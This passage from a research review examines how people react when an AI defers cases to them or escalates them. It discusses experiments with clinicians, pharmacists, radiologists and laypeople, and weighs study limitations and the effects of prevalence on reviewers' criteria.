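Participants were also laypeople with a few minutes of training. Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey, and both did better when they saw the deferral status, although combining the messages affected them slightly differently. Each expert saw only 20 pictures per message, so a single picture changes a score by five percentage points, and these results are weak evidence about experts in general. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific findings to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

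### A test with separate groups

Researchers can remove the contrast by giving different people different messages. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues did this in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) with 196 online participants, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as airplane, bear and boat. Their AI followed a learning-to-defer rule, giving people the photographs it predicted they would classify better than it could.

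One group read that the AI would decide for each photograph whether to label it or pass it on. They classified 20 photographs themselves and, in between, saw five that the AI had already labelled. Another group classified photographs from the same pool that the AI had passed on, but didn't know an AI had chosen them. The informed group got 84.5% right and the uninformed group 83.7%, a difference well within chance. Both groups were also about equally confident in their ability to do the task, at 5.3 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

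This study is the closest to a replication of the Serengeti result, and it found no benefit from knowing about the deferral. But it doesn't refute the earlier finding. With about 65 people in each group and scores that varied this much, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of about five, and a gain of 3.5 points is well within that range.

The routing rule also differed, which may matter more than the sample size. The AI delegated photographs that were much easier for people than average. By comparison, a third group, who classified photographs drawn at random, got only 67.1% right. The AI alone would have got 60% of the delegated photographs right. Anyone who took the message to mean "this one is difficult" would have been wrong, and would probably have noticed after the first few photographs.

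People may also need to know more than the fact that an AI passed a task to them. *Task Delegation from AI to Humans* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups, of which one was told how the delegating AI functioned, one was told about its advantages, and one was told neither. Information about how the AI functioned made people more accurate, while information about its advantages led them to complete more images. If a message gives no reason for the deferral, the reviewer has to guess the routing rule, and her guess may determine whether she works harder, differently or just as before.

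### Time, effort and confidence

Several newer experiments record time, effort or confidence, but each tests something slightly different from a deferral status on its own.

The best timing data from professionals come from a trial with 30 pharmacists, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). The pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescriptions against a reference image. Half saw the AI's advice as a simple set of check marks. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the advice, which showed how unsure the AI was.

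The pharmacists who saw the chart decided faster than the other group, although they should have been slower if signs of doubt make professionals slow down. They were faster in all four combinations of right and wrong fills and right and wrong advice, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds on decisions that took the other group five to nine seconds. They were also more cautious when the AI recommended accepting a prescription. They rejected 5.9% of the correct fills that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% in the other group, and they also rejected more of the wrong fills that it had approved. Under that advice, they behaved as if they were applying a stricter criterion for accepting fills while spending less time on each decision.

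Lester and colleagues had only 15 pharmacists in each group, and those who saw the chart were about seven years younger on average, which may explain some of their speed. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong fills that the AI had approved, so the gap in catching these, 83.3% against 76.7%, is a difference of two answers out of 30. Pharmacists can also use a chart and a recommendation to help them judge a case, but when they are told only that the AI deferred, they have just the case itself.

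In a preregistered experiment from October 2026, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues asked people directly how much mental effort they had put in (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*). They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it withheld advice on two decisions, which the researchers chose at random, and displayed "No advice available." This group had read that the AI would give recommendations when it judged that its input would help.

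People who rated their own financial skills highest reported less mental burden with the AI that sometimes withheld advice, while the others reported no such reduction. If withheld advice mainly signaled difficulty, one might expect people to find the work more demanding. The self-rated experts also accepted the AI's later advice more often, 53.3% of the time instead of 38.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to confident people having fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions, which takes effort.

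These results do not rule out that people concentrated harder on the two decisions without advice. They rated their effort once, at the end, so someone could have worked harder on those two and still found the whole session lighter. The researchers recorded response times, but used them as control variables in analysing whether people accepted later advice. The message also had little chance to affect effort, because participants committed to an answer before learning that the AI had no advice to offer. They also had little reason to read the message as "this is hard". Given what they had been reading about the AI, they could just as naturally have taken it to mean "you don't need help with this one".

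Even a reviewer who expects difficulty may not benefit, because expectations about a set of cases can lead people away from correct answers. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people who saw nine galaxies of one type for every one of the other often gave the same answer several times in a row. The longer the run, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves. The experiment didn't vary what people knew about the deferral, but a reviewer who expects every case to be tricky could similarly abandon a correct first answer.

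Clinicians seem to find cases a little harder when an AI defers. In the hospital study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' average difficulty rating on a four-point scale was 1.17 with no AI, 1.20 when they saw all of the AI's predictions, and 1.27 when it withheld some. The researchers did not test whether these differences were significant.

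## When reviewers take a deferral to mean the AI found nothing

A reviewer may also mistake a deferral for a negative result. If she assumes the AI would have reported any sign of disease, she will take a deferral to mean it found none, and she will want more evidence before calling the case positive. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports errors that fit this pattern. Clinicians in the hospital study missed more diagnoses and treatments when an AI deferred to them than when they had no AI.

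### The hospital experiment

The 259 clinicians came from hospitals in nine US states. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which doctors often misdiagnose. The condition's three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For every patient, the clinicians rated how likely each cause was and then chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The researchers checked the answers against the judgment of at least four physicians who had reviewed the patient's medical record.

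An AI had scored all three causes in each of 45 patients, making 135 predictions. The researchers picked out 28 that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 averaged 91%. Each clinician handled nine patients, the first three without AI. For the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28. A clinician in the second group might read that pneumonia was likely, that COPD was unlikely, and that the AI deferred on heart failure.

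The table covers only the conditions behind those 28 predictions. It gives missed diagnoses as a share of the conditions patients had, and false diagnoses and unnecessary treatments as a share of the conditions they did not have.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
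| False diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, and their treatment accuracy about halfway back. But they missed as many diagnoses as when they saw the bad predictions. They also missed 35% more treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase.

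About half of the 28 conditions were present. In 100 such deferrals, the clinicians would miss three or four more diagnoses than without AI and make about three fewer false ones. Accuracy would barely change, but patients would be worse off if missing heart failure does more harm than falsely diagnosing it.

Under the bell-curve model, only the clinicians' criterion for diagnosis seems to have changed. The two curves lie about 0.9 standard deviations apart both without AI and with deferral, so with deferral the clinicians were about as good at telling who had a condition but demanded more evidence before diagnosing it. A stricter criterion doesn't explain the treatment decisions as well, because it should have reduced unnecessary treatments, and these stayed at about the same level. Either the clinicians also became worse at choosing whom to treat, or the estimates are too rough to show the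 reduction.

Jabbour and colleagues also split the results by training but did not test the differences because the groups were too small. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, about a quarter of the sample, relied on the AI more than physicians did. Their diagnostic accuracy was 72% without AI, 51% with the AI's bad predictions and 66% when the AI deferred. For physicians, the figures were 65%, 59% and 63%. Both groups missed more diagnoses with deferral than without AI, even though they rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. The miss rate was 42% against 32% for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and 48% against 41% for physicians.

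Clinicians were still more accurate with the deferring AI than without AI. On the 107 conditions for which both groups saw predictions, accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every prediction and 86% in the group with deferrals. Across all 135 conditions, these figures imply accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction and 81% with deferral.

### How far to trust the result

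The 81% overstates how well a real system would do, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the correct answers. They did this to study how people respond to the message separately from how well an algorithm can spot its own errors. A real system would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones. This affects the comparison between deferral and no AI less, since the clinician has no prediction for the condition either way.

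Another weakness of that comparison is that the unaided cases always came first. By the fourth patient, clinicians had had some practice and may have been in more of a hurry. Rushing might lead them to select fewer treatments, which would look like an effect of the deferral message. Only the comparison between the two groups that saw AI avoids this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them, and those groups missed diagnoses at nearly the same rate, 44% and 46%. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether clinicians start to miss more diagnoses as the survey goes on.

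The findings about misses also rest on only the conditions that were present, about 14 of the 28, in fewer than the study's 45 patients. The 95% confidence interval for missed diagnoses under deferral runs from 37% to 56%. The increase in missed treatments was the only significant difference between deferral and no AI among six outcomes. If deferral had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about a quarter of the time.

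Diagnostic accuracy fell from 66% to 64%. The drop was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that deferral leaves accuracy unchanged. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a ten-point drop, so they could easily have missed a five-point drop.

A fault in the survey also gave some clinicians the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. Jabbour and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second encounters and found that this did not affect the results. Clinicians who remembered the patient would probably have repeated their first answer, so the fault is more likely to have hidden an effect of the message than to have created one.

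### Why the missed treatments are puzzling

The clinicians who were shown deferrals had already confirmed that a deferral was not a negative result. Before they could see any AI output, the survey asked them what a deferral meant. The options were that the tool believed the patient had the condition, that it did not believe the patient had the condition, or that it "may or may not believe" the patient had it and they should make their own assessment. They could continue only if they chose the third.

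The display should have led them to the same conclusion. The AI showed a low score when it rated a condition unlikely, so a clinician who saw low scores for some conditions and a deferral for another had no reason to think the two meant the same thing.

If anything, a deferral should have made her more suspicious. The reported figures imply that about a third of all 135 conditions were present, compared with about half of the 28. This is because the researchers set the AI's thresholds so that, in a larger group of patients, the number it labelled positive for each condition matched the number who had it. Such an AI makes as many false alarms as misses, so the condition is present in half of its errors, however rare it is. The clinicians were not told enough to work this out, but nothing they were told justified a lower prior either.

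### Cancers that the computer did not mark

In some older systems, no output does mean that the system found nothing. For example, computer-aided detection (CAD) tools for mammography mark areas that might show cancer and leave a film unmarked if they find none. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when such a tool leaves a cancer unmarked.

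Twenty British film readers examined 60 cases along with the output of a tool called R2 ImageChecker. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers had chosen many cancers that the tool had missed, including nine on films it left unmarked and 11 on films it marked only in the wrong places. The readers caught so few of these that the researchers suspected the cases were just very hard. To check, they gave the same films to 19 other readers, who worked without the tool.

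Readers with the tool recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers for further tests, compared with 46% for readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, and without them the figures were 33% and 54%. Readers with the tool also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose films had no marks (6% against 12%). The lower recall rates for both cancers and healthy women suggest that these readers used a stricter criterion, as in the hospital study.

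Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, because the researchers could not assign readers at random. The readers without the tool also recalled more of the cancers that it had marked correctly (90% versus 81%). This difference was not significant, but unmarked cancers can hardly explain it, since the tool had marked all of these. In an earlier trial, 50 readers saw 180 cases both with and without the tool, and it had no significant effect on how many cancers they caught. But the tool missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, so any harm on those could have gone unnoticed in the average.

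All 20 readers with the tool had taken part in that trial, where unmarked films were usually normal. Each of its 60-case sets contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases. Readers who relied on their experience would reasonably have expected a lower rate of cancer among unmarked films than the new set had.

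Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search the film less thoroughly and never see the tumour, or might see something ambiguous and dismiss it because the tool had not marked it. Their reanalysis of the trial supports the second explanation for some cases. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman's film without the tool tended to move closer to "no recall" when they saw the film with it.

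Eye tracking could help show whether a reader missed a tumour or saw it and dismissed it. If her gaze rests on the tumour and she still doesn't call the patient back, she probably saw something and dismissed it. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that showing or hiding CAD output changed how long radiologists looked at lesions and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. The same method could show whether clinicians look less at the evidence for a condition when an AI has deferred on that condition.

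A deferral differs in meaning from an unmarked mammogram. The mammography tool had analysed the whole film, and leaving it unmarked was its only way of reporting a negative. Readers who took an unmarked film as a negative therefore understood the tool correctly, even if they trusted it too much. A clinician who takes "the model defers to you" as a negative has misread the message.

### Headlines without a warning

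People also draw conclusions from a missing warning label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers will find the unlabelled ones more believable, because a headline without a warning might have passed a check. They use Bayes' rule to show that a rational reader should make this adjustment too.

In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. One group saw a "disputed" label on half of the false headlines. The label lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average for unlabelled false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229, a tiny but statistically significant increase, and unlabelled true headlines gained about as much.

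The second experiment used a more conspicuous label and had larger effects. The researchers asked 1,568 people which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that fact-checkers had checked three-quarters of them. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The group that saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines, while the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines.

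The people who saw only "FALSE" stamps were right to trust unlabelled headlines more. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so the chance that one of them was true had risen from 50% to 80%. Their inference was correct on average, though it misled them about the other four.

Adding the "TRUE" stamps removed the basis for this inference, because a headline that had passed a check now carried a stamp. Four of the eight unlabelled headlines were true and four were false. Willingness to share the unlabelled false ones dropped to 26.9%, slightly below the level without any labels. When the researchers asked what a missing label meant, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that fact-checkers had verified the headline, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps.

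The hospital display resembles the version with both stamps, since the AI's high scores marked likely conditions and its low scores marked unlikely ones. If clinicians reasoned as the headline readers did, few should have taken a deferral for a negative result. The parallel is loose, though, because the headline study measured what laypeople would consider sharing, which depends partly on things other than truth, such as how sharing will make them look.

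### Explaining the clinicians' misses

A small share of confused clinicians could have produced the whole change in diagnoses. If one clinician in eight took every deferral to mean that the condition was absent, and the rest ignored the message, missed diagnoses would rise from 39% to about 47% and false ones would fall from 27% to about 24%. These rates are close to the observed 46% and 21%. One in eight, or 12.5%, is lower than the 16.0% of headline readers who misunderstood a missing label even when true headlines were also labeled.

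The comprehension question makes such confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Clinicians had only three answer options, and only about 30% said they had interacted with AI before. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have fully understood the message and suggest more training could help.

In a milder version of this explanation, a clinician knows that a deferral is not a negative result but still feels reassured by it. The correct answer to the comprehension question was that the tool was choosing not to give its input, with no reason given. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people interpret withheld advice according to the reason they are given for it. Without one, clinicians might supply their own, and "there was nothing worth reporting" is an easy one to think of. In that case, many clinicians would lower their ratings a little, whereas confusion about the instructions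 would produce a few very low ratings. The clinicians rated every condition from 0 to 100, so the distribution of their ratings could help show which happened.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses the AI did display came to mind more easily. A clinician who has just read that pneumonia is likely may settle on it and give little thought to heart failure. This could partly be good reasoning, since a patient's breathlessness needs no second explanation once it has one. The problem could not arise in Bondi and colleagues' camera-trap experiment because each picture raised only one question.

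False diagnoses on the 107 conditions with mostly accurate predictions were 15% without AI and 11% in both groups that saw it. This is weak evidence against the explanation that displayed diagnoses came to mind too readily, which might lead clinicians to overdiagnose them, because most of those conditions belonged to patients for whom the AI never deferred. A better test would compare patients for whom the AI rated another condition as likely with those for whom it did not. If the explanation is right, the extra misses should be concentrated in the first group.

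Finally, the researchers suggest that a deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slow, analytic thinking, which some research links to diagnostic errors. This fits the difficulty ratings but not the pattern of errors, because worse thinking should increase both kinds of error, and false diagnoses fell. The two groups also spent about the same time on the whole survey, with medians of 19 and 20 minutes.

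Another possibility, based on the headline study, is that people want some backing before they act. Readers were less willing to share unlabelled headlines when others were stamped "TRUE", and clinicians may likewise have hesitated to treat a condition without the AI's support when they had that support for others. This would explain why missed treatments rose more (35%) than missed diagnoses (18%), although the difference could easily be due to chance.

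An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying the reason given for a missing prediction. Two groups of clinicians would see the AI's predictions for two of three conditions. For the third condition, one group would be told that the model defers, and the other that the tool does not assess it. If the displayed diagnoses draw attention away from the third, or if clinicians want backing before they act, both groups should miss it equally often. If clinicians take a deferral as a negative result, the group told of a deferral should miss it more often. Another group would see deferrals on all three conditions, so that no displayed diagnosis could draw attention away from another. A control group would work without AI throughout.

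Researchers could also ask clinicians, before showing them a patient, how likely a condition is when the AI has deferred on it. Clinicians whose estimate is below the usual rate for such patients are treating the deferral as a negative result. Researchers could repeat the comprehension question at the end to learn how many of these clinicians had misunderstood the message and how many had understood it but felt reassured anyway.

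## When reviewers take an escalation as grounds for suspicion

The hospital clinicians seem to have demanded more evidence before diagnosing when the AI deferred. An escalation should have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who knows the AI picked out a case as risky has good reason to start from a higher prior. Researchers have long studied this kind of expectation without AI by changing how common positive cases are, or how common people believe them to be, while keeping the test cases the same. People usually need less evidence to call a case positive when they expect more positives. But in one live screening trial, radiologists dismissed nearly all the scans that only an AI had flagged.

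### Weaker evidence and longer searches

A reviewer can miss a positive case because she judges the evidence too weak, or because she stops looking before she finds it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading model of visual search with one threshold for how strong the evidence must be (the criterion) and another for how long to search before giving up. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, when targets are rare, people become more cautious about reporting one and also tend to abandon the search sooner. In an escalated queue, where positives are more common, both tendencies should reverse.

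A lower criterion reduces misses and increases false positives. Suppose the employee who declines 84 of 100 fraudulent requests and 16 of 100 honest ones starts to decline on weaker evidence. The counts might rise to 93 and 31. In a queue where 55% of requests are fraudulent, she would decline about 1.4 more honest requests for each extra fraud she stopped. In a random sample with 1% fraud, she would decline about 165 more for each. The same degree of suspicion could therefore be sensible in the queue but unreasonable in the random sample.

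A longer search also reduces misses, but it could raise or lower the number of false positives. The reviewer may find more harmless features that look suspicious, or she may examine a doubtful one long enough to see that it is harmless.

### The same cases at different prevalence

Much of the research follows *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others. They found that people searching pictures for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Caruso and colleagues report that across many such tasks, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

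Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of low prevalence (mostly 2–5%) with prevalence of about 50%. At low prevalence, people's criteria were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in discrimination was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

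These experiments also cover a different range of prevalence from most AI routing. An AI that escalates mammograms might raise prevalence from 0.6% to 5% or 14%, whereas every comparison in the meta-analysis was between a lower prevalence and one of about 50%. Larger differences in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in criterion, so a typical escalation could have an effect well below the meta-analysis average.

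Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested breast radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening workload, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

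The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. False positives rose from 20% to 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A change in criterion probably explains only part of this. Under the bell-curve model, if a shift in criterion alone had cut misses to 12%, false positives would have risen to about 42%. The radiologists also seem to have been better at telling healthy cases from diseased ones in the session, perhaps because they searched harder, although 50 healthy cases are too few for a precise estimate.

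Besides the difference in prevalence between the clinic and the session, the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, since people should be more motivated when they believe they are examining real patients. But a radiologist in a study can flag a doubtful scan without putting a woman through needless tests, and that could lower the radiologist's criterion at any prevalence.

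An earlier laboratory experiment avoided this problem by showing radiological images at five levels of prevalence, all under study conditions. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no detectable difference to how well the 14 readers told abnormal images from normal ones. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the readers' confidence ratings and found that, for both normal and abnormal images, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. Their criterion for calling an image abnormal seemed to have moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

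A similar reversal occurs when people sort dots ranging from blue to purple and nobody tells them whether they are right. As blue dots become rarer, people call more of the borderline dots blue. The same process could make a reviewer of escalated cases less suspicious, because a faint shadow may look harmless after a run of obvious cancers.

### Being told the prevalence and experiencing it

A reviewer might learn that her queue is rich in positives because someone tells her or because she keeps finding them. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of being told. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, 15 of them abnormal. The researchers varied the number of abnormal images they told the radiologists to expect.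 One group heard 9 before one reading and 15 before the other, and another group heard 15 and 22. A third group heard 15 before one reading and no number before the other.

The announced prevalence had no significant effect on how well radiologists told abnormal images from normal ones, but they looked at more points on each image and spent longer on it when they expected more abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports an average time on normal images of 8–10 seconds at the lowest announced prevalence and 17–18 seconds at the highest. This comparison overstates the effect because the lowest and highest numbers went to different groups, one of which was slower throughout. *Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?*, a follow-up paper with the same design, reports that the median time rose from 8.5 to 11.8 seconds in the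 group that heard 9 and then 15, and from 17.0 to 18.3 seconds in the group that heard 15 and 22.

In the follow-up, radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images found 87% of the abnormal ones and wrongly called 18% of the normal ones abnormal. When the same radiologists expected 15, the figures were 92% and 27%. Under the bell-curve model, their discrimination was almost identical in the two readings, so this looks like a change in criterion alone. With seven radiologists in the group, though, it could easily be chance. In the group that expected 15 and then 22, the false positive rate rose from 47% to 55%, and the share of abnormal images found stayed at 93%.

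An exact count may also work differently from a general warning. A radiologist who has been told that 15 images are abnormal, and has already found 15, has a reason to relax. No reviewer of a real queue would have that reason. In the third group, radiologists spent a median of 18.6 seconds on normal images when given no number and 14.5 seconds when told 15.

Another experiment raised expectations through the patient's clinical history, which is closer to how doctors come to suspect disease in practice. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, 33 radiologists searched the same 47 chest X-rays for signs of malignancy. Higher expectations led to more false positives, but Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) note in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that the radiologists did not find significantly more of the abnormalities.

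Lyu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Trueblood's group told people, before each block of blood-cell images, how common cancerous cells would be. When told they were rare, both novices and experts became stricter about calling a cell cancerous, even without feedback on their answers. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that novices mainly leaned towards one answer before examining the cell, while the expectation had more effect on how experts evaluated the image. If escalation has the same effect on experts, a reviewer could find it hard to report how strongly the file alone points to a positive case, because her suspicion would already have affected how she read it.

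When no one announces a change in prevalence, people seem to adjust to it mainly if they learn whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, judge whether white blood cells were cancerous. They didn't tell participants the prevalence, which started at 50% and dropped to 20% after 120 images. Participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct became stricter after the drop, the professionals less so than the novices. Without this feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly.

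Some of the novices started with feedback and then moved on to a set without it, in which half of the cells were again cancerous. They kept their strict criterion and showed no sign of relaxing it over 120 images. A reviewer who moves from an ordinary queue to an escalated one might likewise keep her old criterion if nobody tells her about the change and she rarely learns how her cases turn out.

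Telling people about each case separately may have less effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two experiments in which a cue before each picture showed how likely it was to contain a target. The cues did not significantly change the prevalence effect, and people relied more on how often they had seen targets overall. By contrast, *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites experiments in which telling people at the start that targets were rare was enough to produce the effect, even after long exposure to the task.

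If these results carry over to escalation, a reviewer may respond more to hearing that everything in her queue is high-risk than to flags on individual cases in a mixed queue. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, and an AI's flag may carry more authority than a cue in a laboratory search task.

### Breast radiologists and a half-cancer set

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three breast radiologists 758 Swedish mammograms from 2010 to 2013. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years, a far higher share than in any screening list. The radiologists shared the work of reading each scan twice and discussing any that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with scores and image marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers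 did not tell them how common cancer was in the set.

The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who had read the same scans in ordinary screening. The last row shows what the AI flagged by itself.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI alone (flagged) | 69% | 4% |

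Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to prevalence. They suggest that the study radiologists gradually realised how much cancer the set contained and unintentionally became more willing to recall women. The blood-cell results cast some doubt on this, because participants in that study did not adjust to a new prevalence without feedback. But Lyu and colleagues also point out that people who are sure of their judgments can estimate prevalence without feedback, and a radiologist who sees an obvious tumour every few scans will soon notice that cancer is unusually common in the set.

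But a change in criterion cannot explain the whole difference. Under the bell-curve model, if the original readers had relaxed their criterion until they recalled 81% of the women with cancer, they would have recalled only about 6% of the healthy women. The study radiologists recalled 33% of the healthy women, so they were much worse at telling the two groups apart.

Other features of the study could account for this. The study radiologists were not the original readers, and they saw no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms. The original readers had the biopsy history and symptoms. A false positive in the study also wouldn't send anyone for unnecessary tests. Prevalence may well have contributed to the rise in recalls, but the comparison can't show how much. To measure its effect, researchers would need to give comparable radiologists the same test scans with the same background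 information, and vary only the proportion of cancer cases in the rest of the list.

The comparison between reading with and without AI is better controlled because the same radiologists read the same scans, although they always did the session with AI second. With AI, they recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. They also missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer overall.

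The designers had set the AI's cut-off for ordinary screening, where a missing flag is strong reassurance. At the German programme's prevalence, about 2 in every 1,000 unflagged scans would be from women with cancer. In the half-cancer set, 118 of the 482 unflagged scans were, or 24%. A radiologist who found a missing flag as reassuring as she would in ordinary screening would therefore dismiss too many cancers. Her sense that the set contained many cancers could prevent this only if she also applied it to the unflagged scans.

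The set also differs from a real escalated queue because the researchers chose the cancers at random, so it included the 118 that the AI would not have escalated at its usual cut-off.

### When a scan comes back after a normal reading

The German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues shows how radiologists respond to escalations involving real patients. The system had a "safety net" for scans that the AI rated as highly suspicious. A radiologist first read the scan without seeing that rating. If she marked it as unsuspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to keep or change her decision.

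Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. So at least 9.1% of the women whose scans triggered a displayed alert had cancer, compared with 0.64% of all women in the AI group. The true rate may be higher, because nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

The 9.1% already accounts for the radiologist's first reading, because an alert appeared only after she had marked the scan as unsuspicious. Even after that reading, the chance of cancer was at least 14 times the group average. A radiologist who stuck to her first decision because cancer is rare in screening would have been using the wrong prior.

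The radiologists seem to have been selective in treating alerts as grounds for suspicion. They rejected more than half of the alerts, and half of the ones they accepted did not lead to a recall. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women in the study. The researchers plan to follow the later health of the women whose alerts were rejected, which would help show whether the radiologists should have accepted more.

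We can't tell from the results how much of this came from suspicion alone. The alert also showed the radiologist where to look, which could help her find a tumour she had overlooked even if her criterion stayed the same. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but a second radiologist read every scan and might have caught some of them. Still, the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the estimated gain in detection across the whole study was about one per 1,000, so most of them could well have been missed without the alert.

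A flag can be much weaker evidence of cancer under a different routing rule. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an AI sent scans for an additional review after two radiologists had read them. Over three phases, the AI flagged 2,606 scans, and the process led to 70 more recalls and 24 more cancer diagnoses. That is at least 0.9 cancers per 100 flags, about a tenth of the German figure. The AI flagged between 7% and 11% of scans in each phase, while only 1.5% triggered the German safety net. The two earlier readings had also left fewer cancers to find. The extra reviewers therefore had reason to be less suspicious of a flagged scan than the German reviewers were.

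### When reviewers discount an AI's flag

Reviewers can also give an escalation too little weight. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, a flag from the AI or from either radiologist sent a scan to the same consensus discussion, which makes it possible to look for this. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared how often the discussion led to a recall, depending on who had flagged the scan.

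| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 28.3 |

After discussing a scan, reviewers were three times as likely to recall the woman if only one radiologist had flagged it as if only the AI had. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. Similarly, when a scan had two flags, reviewers recalled more women if both came from radiologists than if one came from the AI, but those recalls led to far fewer cancer diagnoses. The true difference in cancer rates may be larger, because cancers were found only in women who were recalled, and reviewers recalled fewer of those with AI flags.

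Dembrower and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much radiologists rely on an AI and on a colleague. Another explanation they raise, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, is that the scans only the AI flagged may show signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the people in the discussion could have taken the AI seriously, looked carefully at the area it marked, and seen nothing to justify a recall.

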